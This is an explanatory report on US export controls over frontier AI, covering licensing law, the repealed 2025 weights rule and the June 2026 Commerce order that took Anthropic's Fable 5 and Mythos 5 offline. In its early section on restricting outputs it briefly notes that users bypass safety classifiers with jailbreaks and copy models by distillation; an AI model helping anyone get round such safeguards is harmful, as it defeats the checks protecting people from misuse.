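# Export controls on access to advanced AI models: real policy or public rhetoric

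## What can be restricted: weights, remote use, outputs and chips

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and know-how may go to foreign countries and foreign people. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In AI, they applied almost only to chips until the June order, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the first enforcement of export controls against access to a model. Governments and companies now say that they restrict who may use frontier models, the most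 capable AI models at a given time. The meaning of such a statement depends first on what the restriction covers, because a model is not a single object that can be shipped.

### Four things a state can restrict

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no later rule can recall those copies. Weights are much like an ordinary export, since they are a file that can leave the country. But as Rozenshtein points out, a rule against exporting them would not affect the ordinary customers of a closed model, who never receive the file. It would apply to the developer's own employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including the researchers best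 placed to fix whatever worried the government.

Remote use means using a model whose weights stay on someone else's servers, through a chat page or an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer decides who gets an account, but cloud companies that resell the model can also cut off access. The British broadcaster LBC reported that in June Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Restricting use by nationality also requires knowing each user's nationality. Anthropic could not check this in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. It is unsettled whether US law treats a foreigner's prompt and the model's reply as an export at all.

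A state or a company can also leave a model open to the public and block particular outputs, such as working code for a cyberattack. Developers do this partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and stop it when the request or the answer looks harmful. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. It offered the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of approved cybersecurity partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. US export rules might also apply to outputs, because they define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes.

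Blocks on outputs apply to users of every nationality, and users can bypass them with a jailbreak, a way of making a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A developer can also use harmless answers to copy part of a model's ability without its weights, by training another model on them. This is called distillation.

The chips that train and run models are the most familiar target for export law because they are physical goods with a maker, a buyer and a shipping address. But data center operators buy chips from companies such as Nvidia and rent them out, so a chip, like a model, can serve a user on another continent. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that Chinese companies could use advanced US chips remotely even though US rules restricted physical sales to China. In November 2026 the Bureau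 of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use exports, issued a rule to restrict this. According to its announcement (BIS, 2026), remote arrangements through data centers in third countries could get round the existing restrictions. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, or owned by a parent there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

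Someone who rents chips can use them to run any model or train a new one, while a customer of a remote model gets only its answers. The two kinds of access are easy to confuse because both happen over a network.

A control on one of these four things can leave the other three unrestricted. A company that cannot buy chips at home may rent them abroad, and a developer's ban on foreign accounts does not restrict who owns a data center. Weights are a partial exception, because anyone who obtains them and has the chips to run them can use the model without an account or the developer's classifiers. Controls on remote use and outputs therefore work only as long as outsiders cannot obtain the weights.

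### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president broad power over dual-use exports and, unlike the statutes before it, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). BIS applies the act through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

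An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR". Nearly everything of US origin is, including software and technical know-how, but that alone does not mean the exporter needs a license. The license requirement depends on the item's control status, destination, end use and end user (BIS, 2024). Control status comes from the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and gives each entry a classification number and a reason for control.

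An item that is not on the list can still need a license because of who will use it or what they will use it for. One BIS rule, for example, requires a license to send any item subject to the EAR to the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries if the exporter has "knowledge" that it is going there. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a person's willful avoidance of the facts.

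The exporter then applies to BIS. Within nine days of registering the application, the Commerce Department must grant it, give notice of denial, return it as unnecessary, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that does not respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency committees, the highest of which consists of the cabinet secretaries, and can then go to the president. The committees must finish within 90 days of registration, but the president has no deadline. The committee process can take longer than 90 days because BIS does not count some steps, such as certain checks it makes through government channels before licensing.

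When BIS denies a license, it must state the legal basis, and the exporter can appeal. One ground for appeal is foreign availability, which means that a non-US source can readily supply a comparable item in sufficient quantity. In that case, the denial hurts the American seller without depriving the buyer.

The effect of a license requirement depends largely on the review policy that BIS attaches to it, so the effect can change a great deal while the requirement stays in the rules. For exports to military intelligence services, the policy is a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, the outcome is open. In January 2026 the administration moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that meet conditions on matters such as security and testing, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS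 Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

BIS approves most license applications. It processed nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023 and approved 85 percent of them, in 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). A senators' letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) reports that the average had risen to 62 days by 2025 and that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. That average is still within the limit, but some applications can take far longer. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of US technology exporters by the think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 gave substantive answers, and CSIS could not verify them, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such waits are.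 It does show how delay can work as a refusal that nobody has to justify, since a company whose model leads its rivals by a few months could lose that lead while it waits.

An exporter who ships without a required license risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Without a criminal trial, BIS can also impose an administrative fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and bar the violator from US export transactions. (The dollar figure dates from January 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains why it did not rise this year.) For a large company, the multiple matters more than the fixed sum. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, and its Korean subsidiary agreed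 to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China. BIS said the amount reflected the maximum of twice the transactions' value, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026).

### Published lists and private letters

BIS usually controls end users by naming them on a public list, which the listed companies and exporters' competitors can also read. The best known is the Entity List, and a listing there binds everyone involved in a transaction subject to the EAR.

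BIS can also require a single company to get a license for a given export by sending it a private "is-informed" letter, which binds only the recipient. Each letter sets out which items or activities need a license, what review policy BIS will follow and how to apply. BIS stresses in its guidance that ignoring a letter brings the same penalties as ignoring any other license requirement. Clauses in different parts of the regulations give BIS this authority. The rule on military intelligence services, for instance, allows BIS to inform exporters of a requirement "individually by specific notice" as well as by publication.

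Is-informed letters differ from published rules mainly in that they are secret and each covers one company. The government does not publish the letters, and it has often followed them with broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nvidia received letters about its sales to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The usual argument for letters is speed, since BIS can skip the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule, but a published rule can also be quick. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips for public inspection on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19.

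The June order on Anthropic's models also took this form, as Harvard Law Review confirmed from the text Bloomberg published. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Commerce can therefore impose a license requirement on its own, though several departments may weigh in on license applications.

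### Deemed exports

US law counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, and any organization not incorporated in the United States. Press accounts usually say "foreign national". Deemed exports include releases of source code, which programmers write and read, but not of object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

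Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology counts as released if a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item or hears about it in conversation. Anyone who causes a release by sharing access information needs the same authorization as for an export.

Universities and technology companies have worked under the deemed export rule for years. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export licenses in 2019, about 4 percent of all license applications, and about 44 percent of them concerned Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a control covered model weights as technology and required a license for exports to Canada, a Canadian engineer on a work visa at an AI developer's San Francisco office could not open the weights file without a license.

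### Telling policy from rhetoric

Four questions help to decide how real a restriction is.

1. Does it have legal force? A license requirement does, because violating it carries penalties. A government's request does not, and a company's own terms of service are a private contract.
2. Does it apply alike to like cases? If two models can do the same dangerous thing and the rule covers one of them, the danger alone does not explain the rule.
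3. Does it change who can use the model? Some people must lose access, or fail to get access that they would otherwise have had.
4. Does it keep the capability from those it targets? They may find the same ability in another model, or reach the same model by another path.

Whether a measure is legally binding does not determine how much it restricts access. A White House order of June 2, 2026 invited developers to submit new models for government review before release, and expressly created no mandatory licensing. Yet according to press reports cited by HSF Kramer, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a smaller group of approved organizations. A company that agrees to such a request changes who can use its model without being legally required to, though HSF Kramer doubts that the choice is really free when the alternative is export controls. A binding license requirement,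 meanwhile, has little effect on access if BIS approves nearly every application.

Cutting off access to a model does not always remove the capability, because users may have substitutes. Since 1969, Congress has told the government to consider foreign availability before it controls an item, and the same reasoning applies to AI. A user cut off from one model loses the capability only if they cannot get an equal one, such as a rival company's product, a foreign open-weight model or their own model on rented chips. A restriction can also affect far more people than intended, as when an order about foreigners left Americans without a model, and still fail to stop a determined adversary who has an alternative.

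Unequal treatment is harder to interpret. It makes a control less effective, since users can switch to whatever the rule doesn't cover, and it raises doubts about motive. But BIS has often sent a letter to one company first and published a general rule later, so a lone letter may be a step toward a general rule or may single out that company. Only the government's later treatment of comparable models can show which it was.

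## The withdrawn US license rule for model weights

The United States has had one general rule that required a license to export model weights. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last full week of the Biden administration, as part of a larger regulation on AI chips. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the regulation.

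The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included the license rule for model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The framework took effect on January 13, 2025, with a compliance date of May 15 for most provisions. Most of it dealt with chips. The controls on weights were new, since BIS had until then tried to control AI only through hardware.

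BIS justified the rule on the grounds that more capable models could support cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance, and help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), BIS had also seen Chinese companies buy restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it thought weights would be even harder to contain because anyone who has copied them can instantly send them anywhere.

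### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, where 4 is the category for computers and E stands for technology. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". Operations are the arithmetic steps of training, both in the first run on a large body of text and in any later training.

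BIS chose this measure because it considered the amount of computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. A developer can also estimate the computation before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured.

The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small share of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

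DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, also well below the threshold. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 34 trillion training tokens would just exceed it, at about 1.02 × 10²⁶.

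BIS estimated that fewer than five models in the world exceeded the threshold, according to Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items*. They are hard to identify because the developers of closed models rarely disclose parameter or token counts. The clearest candidate is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Outside estimates put its training compute at several times 10²⁶ operations. Similar estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

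The threshold could also rise without a new decision by BIS. A note to the entry excluded every model trained with fewer operations than it takes to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. This applied the principle of foreign availability to models. A developer could determine itself whether its model qualified for the exclusion, or ask BIS for a ruling.

The note expressed a level of ability as a number of training operations, but some developers need far fewer operations than others to reach the same level. Suppose an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations performs as well as a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Under the note's wording, the closed model would still need a license because its developer used far more operations than that level of ability requires, even though an equally capable model was free to download.

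### Which companies and countries were exempt

The rule required a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, but exempted recipients that the US government trusted. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, lists the United States and 18 other destinations. Ten are in the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the rest are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

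Where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters mattered more than where the servers were. A company from one of the listed countries could receive weights without a license if it kept them in a building that met the rule's security standards. The building could be almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. Microsoft, for example, could have kept a controlled model in a data center in Brazil that met the standards, but a Brazilian company would have needed a license to hold the same weights, even in London. BIS would have reviewed the Brazilian company's application under a presumption of denial.

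That presumption applied to Poland, Israel and Singapore as much as to China. The rule gave these middle countries a quota for chips but none for weights.

The rule also waived the deemed export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the listed countries. A Canadian or Chinese engineer permanently employed by an American AI developer could so have worked with the weights in San Francisco without a license. The exemption would have addressed most of Rozenshtein's objection about developers' own foreign researchers.

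The exemption's demanding security standards required a company to keep the weights on dedicated machines, vet the staff who could enter the data center alone, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to extract the whole model within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed API. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Extracting it in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes per second, so this condition would have applied to almost any ordinary network connection.

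The rule did not restrict remote use, so a customer in Warsaw who could not have held a copy of a model could still have sent it questions. The rule's guidelines for approved foreign data centers said that providing API access to models was "not prohibited", and that this would change only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

### Models trained abroad on US chips

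A license rule limited to American developers would have been easy to avoid by training the model elsewhere. BIS extended its license rule using the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS was already using the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips made in foreign factories with American tools.

For weights, the rule treated the data center as the factory. Any closed model above the threshold was subject to the EAR if it was produced in a foreign data center that consisted of controlled chips or computers, or had them as a "major component". A French company with no American employees or investors that trained such a model near Paris on Nvidia chips would still have needed a US license to give the weights to a customer in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model or storing its weights at lower precision did not exempt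 it.

Gibson Dunn called the rule's scope "breathtaking". Production of most advanced chips depends on US technology, so few closed models above the threshold would have fallen outside the rule. The firm also doubted that BIS could enforce the rule abroad, since it was unclear whether foreign developers would know about it or comply. Unlike chips, which have to pass through customs, model weights can move between two servers in the same foreign city without BIS knowing.

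BIS had some influence over companies that rent out chips. In the rule, BIS warned them that if they helped a company from outside the listed countries train a model above the threshold, the weights were likely to leave the country, and that they could share responsibility if no one had obtained a license. They were supposed to ask the customer about its plans. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that this could have extended export law to training services sold inside the United States to foreign companies' American subsidiaries.

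### From non-enforcement to repeal

Accounts of when the rule ended differ by a year and a half. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says BIS "rescinded" it in May 2025. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) says more precisely that the Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission on May 13. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and the department said a Federal Register notice would formalize the rescission. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed on the books until that notice appeared 18 months later.

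In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The question matters because agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can overturn them. Two months later, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* noted that formal rescission "still has not occurred". On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that, according to its published plan, would rescind "portions" of the framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS withdrew the draft on March 13.

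The Diffusion Rule had moved a 2023 license requirement for chips to a different part of the regulations. After BIS decided not to enforce the new rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement was suspended too. BIS explained that the requirement was not suspended, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The repeal came in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips (91 FR 74970). The rule took effect on November 19 and removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, from an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), lists the other deletions on weights, including the license requirement, the claim over models trained abroad, the warning to cloud companies and the definition of "model weights".

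The rule's rescission took legal effect on November 19, 2026. On May 13, 2025, the government had only announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. It was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

In May 2025, BIS justified withdrawing the rule by calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation", and promised a "much simpler rule", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Those complaints fit the chip quotas, which covered most of the world and had drawn protests from industry and allied governments. They are less convincing for a license requirement that applied to fewer than five models. They also don't address BIS's own argument from four months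 earlier, that the weights of the most capable models could help people build weapons.

Nothing replaced the control on weights, and no entry on the Commerce Control List now specifically covers the weights of frontier models. The November 2026 rule replaced the old chip control with a narrower one, and BIS did not mention model weights when it announced the change. Some general rules still apply. For example, a developer would still need a license to send closed weights to a Chinese military intelligence service, and BIS can still impose a license requirement on a single company by letter.

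The repeal probably changed little for developers of closed models, who already guard their weights as their most valuable trade secret. It had more practical effect in removing security standards for weights stored abroad, which would have applied from January 2026. Without them, export law largely leaves developers to decide how well to protect copies in foreign data centers.

### Why published weights were left out

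The rule would have required a license for private transfers of model weights, such as a sale to one company in São Paulo, but not for posting the same weights online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them.

The rule exempted open-weight models under a long-standing exclusion for "published" material. The EAR do not apply to most technology and software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. The rule also exempted models derived from published ones, unless the new developer's additional training reached 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

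BIS also defended the exemption on its merits, saying that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks". *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post that quotes this statement, counts the exemption among three that made the rule "largely symbolic". That judgment is too harsh if closed models are far ahead of open ones, because the most dangerous abilities then exist only in weights that the rule covered. It is about right if open models trail by a few months, since the rule would delay a foreign user only by that long.

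Another reason, a practical one, is that nobody can recall published weights. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out that a website can delete the file, but users who have downloaded it can share it in other ways. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a network in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

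BIS could narrow the exclusion, which is part of its own regulations, and has done so before. Since 2020, certain computer files for making guns have remained under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for model weights would raise constitutional problems, and the closest precedent is the 1990s dispute over encryption.

### The encryption precedent and the First Amendment

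At the start of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a license from the State Department. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could carry abroad and scan.

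Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a license to publish it is a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. US courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech.

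Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed, two to one. By then the Commerce Department had taken over the encryption rules. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. They also found that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no adequate court review.

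The decision did not become a binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges. In January 2000, before any court had made it do so, the government gave up most of the control by letting people post encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. A few months later another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were lawful.

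Model weights are a harder case for the publisher than Snuffle was. People write and read source code, but a training process produces weights, and nobody can read an idea from a list of 500 billion numbers. A court could decide that a weights file is closer to a machine than to an essay. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and a ban would restrict that exchange whether or not the file is readable.

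No court has settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections. The Bernstein panel's objections suggest what those protections would have to cover. The present system would have trouble providing them, because the president has no deadline for deciding a disputed license application and ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies.

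### Where controls on open-weight models could still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even for open-weight models. A chokepoint is a stage that everyone has to pass through and that a government can reach.

The government could require a license before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. This would be technically simple for American companies, but it is the kind of prior restraint that Bernstein fought. It would also do little about foreign developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that Chinese support for open weights takes advantage of the lack of US legal tools for regulating published weights. It also finds that Beijing is moving toward security reviews for China's most capable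 models.

The remaining point of control is the chips, since weights are useless without hardware to run them. Limits on chips can slow a country that wants to train the next frontier model or serve an existing one to millions of people, because both take thousands of chips. They are a poor way to stop a small group that needs only one copy of a model and one server. The published weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which President Trump said in December 2025 that approved customers in China could buy.

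## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's license requirement for weights, and no other US export rule specifically covered AI models. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on both models by private letter. It lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for some American organizations in a second letter on June 26, and withdrew the requirement entirely in a third on June 30.

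Anthropic had been widening access to its strongest cybersecurity models in stages. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and agencies an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their own software. The program later grew to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public.

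US officials had a chance to test Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to organize thousands of hours of attempts to defeat the model's safeguards.

### The letter of June 12

Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), citing Politico, reports that officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. It is unclear when the 90 minutes began. NDTV's *US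 order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, citing The New York Times, attributes the deadline to a message from the White House. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes it as the time allowed for complying with the letter.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute.

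Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Amodei. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes its central requirement that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transfers covered: sending a model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States.

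Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter restricted the models by territory as well as by citizenship. Press accounts of a ban on foreign nationals were therefore only roughly right. If remote use counts as an export, which is disputed, the letter also covered an American who logged in from London. A German engineer with a green card could have used the models in San Francisco without a license, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person.

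Lutnick's June letter had no exemptions. It applied the same restrictions to Canada as to China, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, would have exempted companies from 18 allied destinations and the permanent foreign staff of American developers.

To apply for a license, Anthropic had to use SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, and mention the letter in its application. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Lutnick cited legal provisions on military intelligence and emerging technology but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so Anthropic could not tell from the letter what would lead BIS to lift them.

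On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, who in the administration would decide, and whether any other developer had received or would receive such a letter. They requested answers by June 26.

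Anthropic could in principle have kept the models available under license, but it would have needed licenses covering every affected foreign national, as the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* points out. By the senators' figures, BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, more than three times as long as the order lasted, so the license requirement at first worked as a ban. Anthropic resolved this through negotiation, which began on June 15, three days after the letter, when its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.

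### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic did not know its users' nationality. According to the R Street Institute, a customer opens an account by giving an email address and filling in a form that does not ask about citizenship. The company can also see the network address of each request, but the address only suggests a country, and users can easily disguise it.

ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* explains that blocking users by country is much simpler than blocking them by citizenship, which requires identifying every user. Even a perfect location filter would not have complied with the June letter, which also covered foreign persons inside the United States. Such a filter could not distinguish a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from an American colleague on the same office network.

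Many requests also arrive through other companies' software. A business can build Fable 5 into a coding tool or a sales platform, which then sends requests through the API under the business's account. Anthropic sees one customer, but the tool's users may be thousands of employees in several countries, or the business's own customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also mentions autonomous agents, which can call a model without a person typing anything. It also warns about tools that adopt the latest model automatically, since a company with such a tool could have been using Fable 5 without having chosen it.

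Even for Mythos 5, whose partner organizations Anthropic had chosen itself, the company would still have needed to know the citizenship of each analyst who logged in. Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that security companies rely on non-citizens in engineering, research and product jobs. She said a broad restriction could split up such teams and push people toward less visible workarounds.

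To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship or permanent residency from individual subscribers. Business customers would have had to check their own staff, since Anthropic cannot tell who is using a shared account. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which users, business units and countries had access, and to find every internal tool that could call the models. Companies would then have to block or reroute those calls, and record when access stopped and which model was used instead. Cloud companies that resell the models would need matching controls.

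Parts of this system already exist, since the deemed export rule makes employers check the citizenship of some engineers. Banks must verify who their customers are, but R Street notes that AI companies have no such duty. R Street calls compliance with the order "completely impossible", which is fair for sorting hundreds of millions of consumers in one evening but too strong for a program of about 150 known organizations with some weeks to prepare. Identity checks would also leave a gap, because the order did not stop an American from sending a model's answers to someone abroad.

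### Who lost access

Ordinary customers were the largest group affected. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It had been out for only three days, so the figure probably includes everyone with access to it, and far fewer people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, so most customers lost an improvement they had just received but could keep using the older model.

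Some American businesses said the loss was far more serious. Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company with its developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Its complaint, quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026), called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking an injunction has to argue irreparable harm, so the wording is weak evidence of how badly Legion suffered. But the complaint does show how the order could directly affect an American company, because Legion's developers in Canada would have stayed locked out even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly.

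The suspension took Mythos away from security teams that were using it as intended. Gloster said that companies were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses, and that the suspension shortened the time they had before attackers learned to use similar models. On June 14 a group of security and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick to lift the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* put the number of signers at nearly 80, while Bloomberg Government put it at more than a hundred. The executives argued that taking the best models from defenders was dangerous because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

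Some analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) also lost access to Mythos 5, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos, which they had been authorized to use through Project Glasswing. NSA staff are US citizens, so the letter did not require anyone to cut them off. They seem to have lost access because it depended on a program that Anthropic had suspended.

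The European Union had access to Mythos for days at most. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that access, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) by Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. The institute adds that the restrictions also shut out safety institutes and cyber defenders in allied countries, which weakened the evidence available for dealing with a shared crisis.

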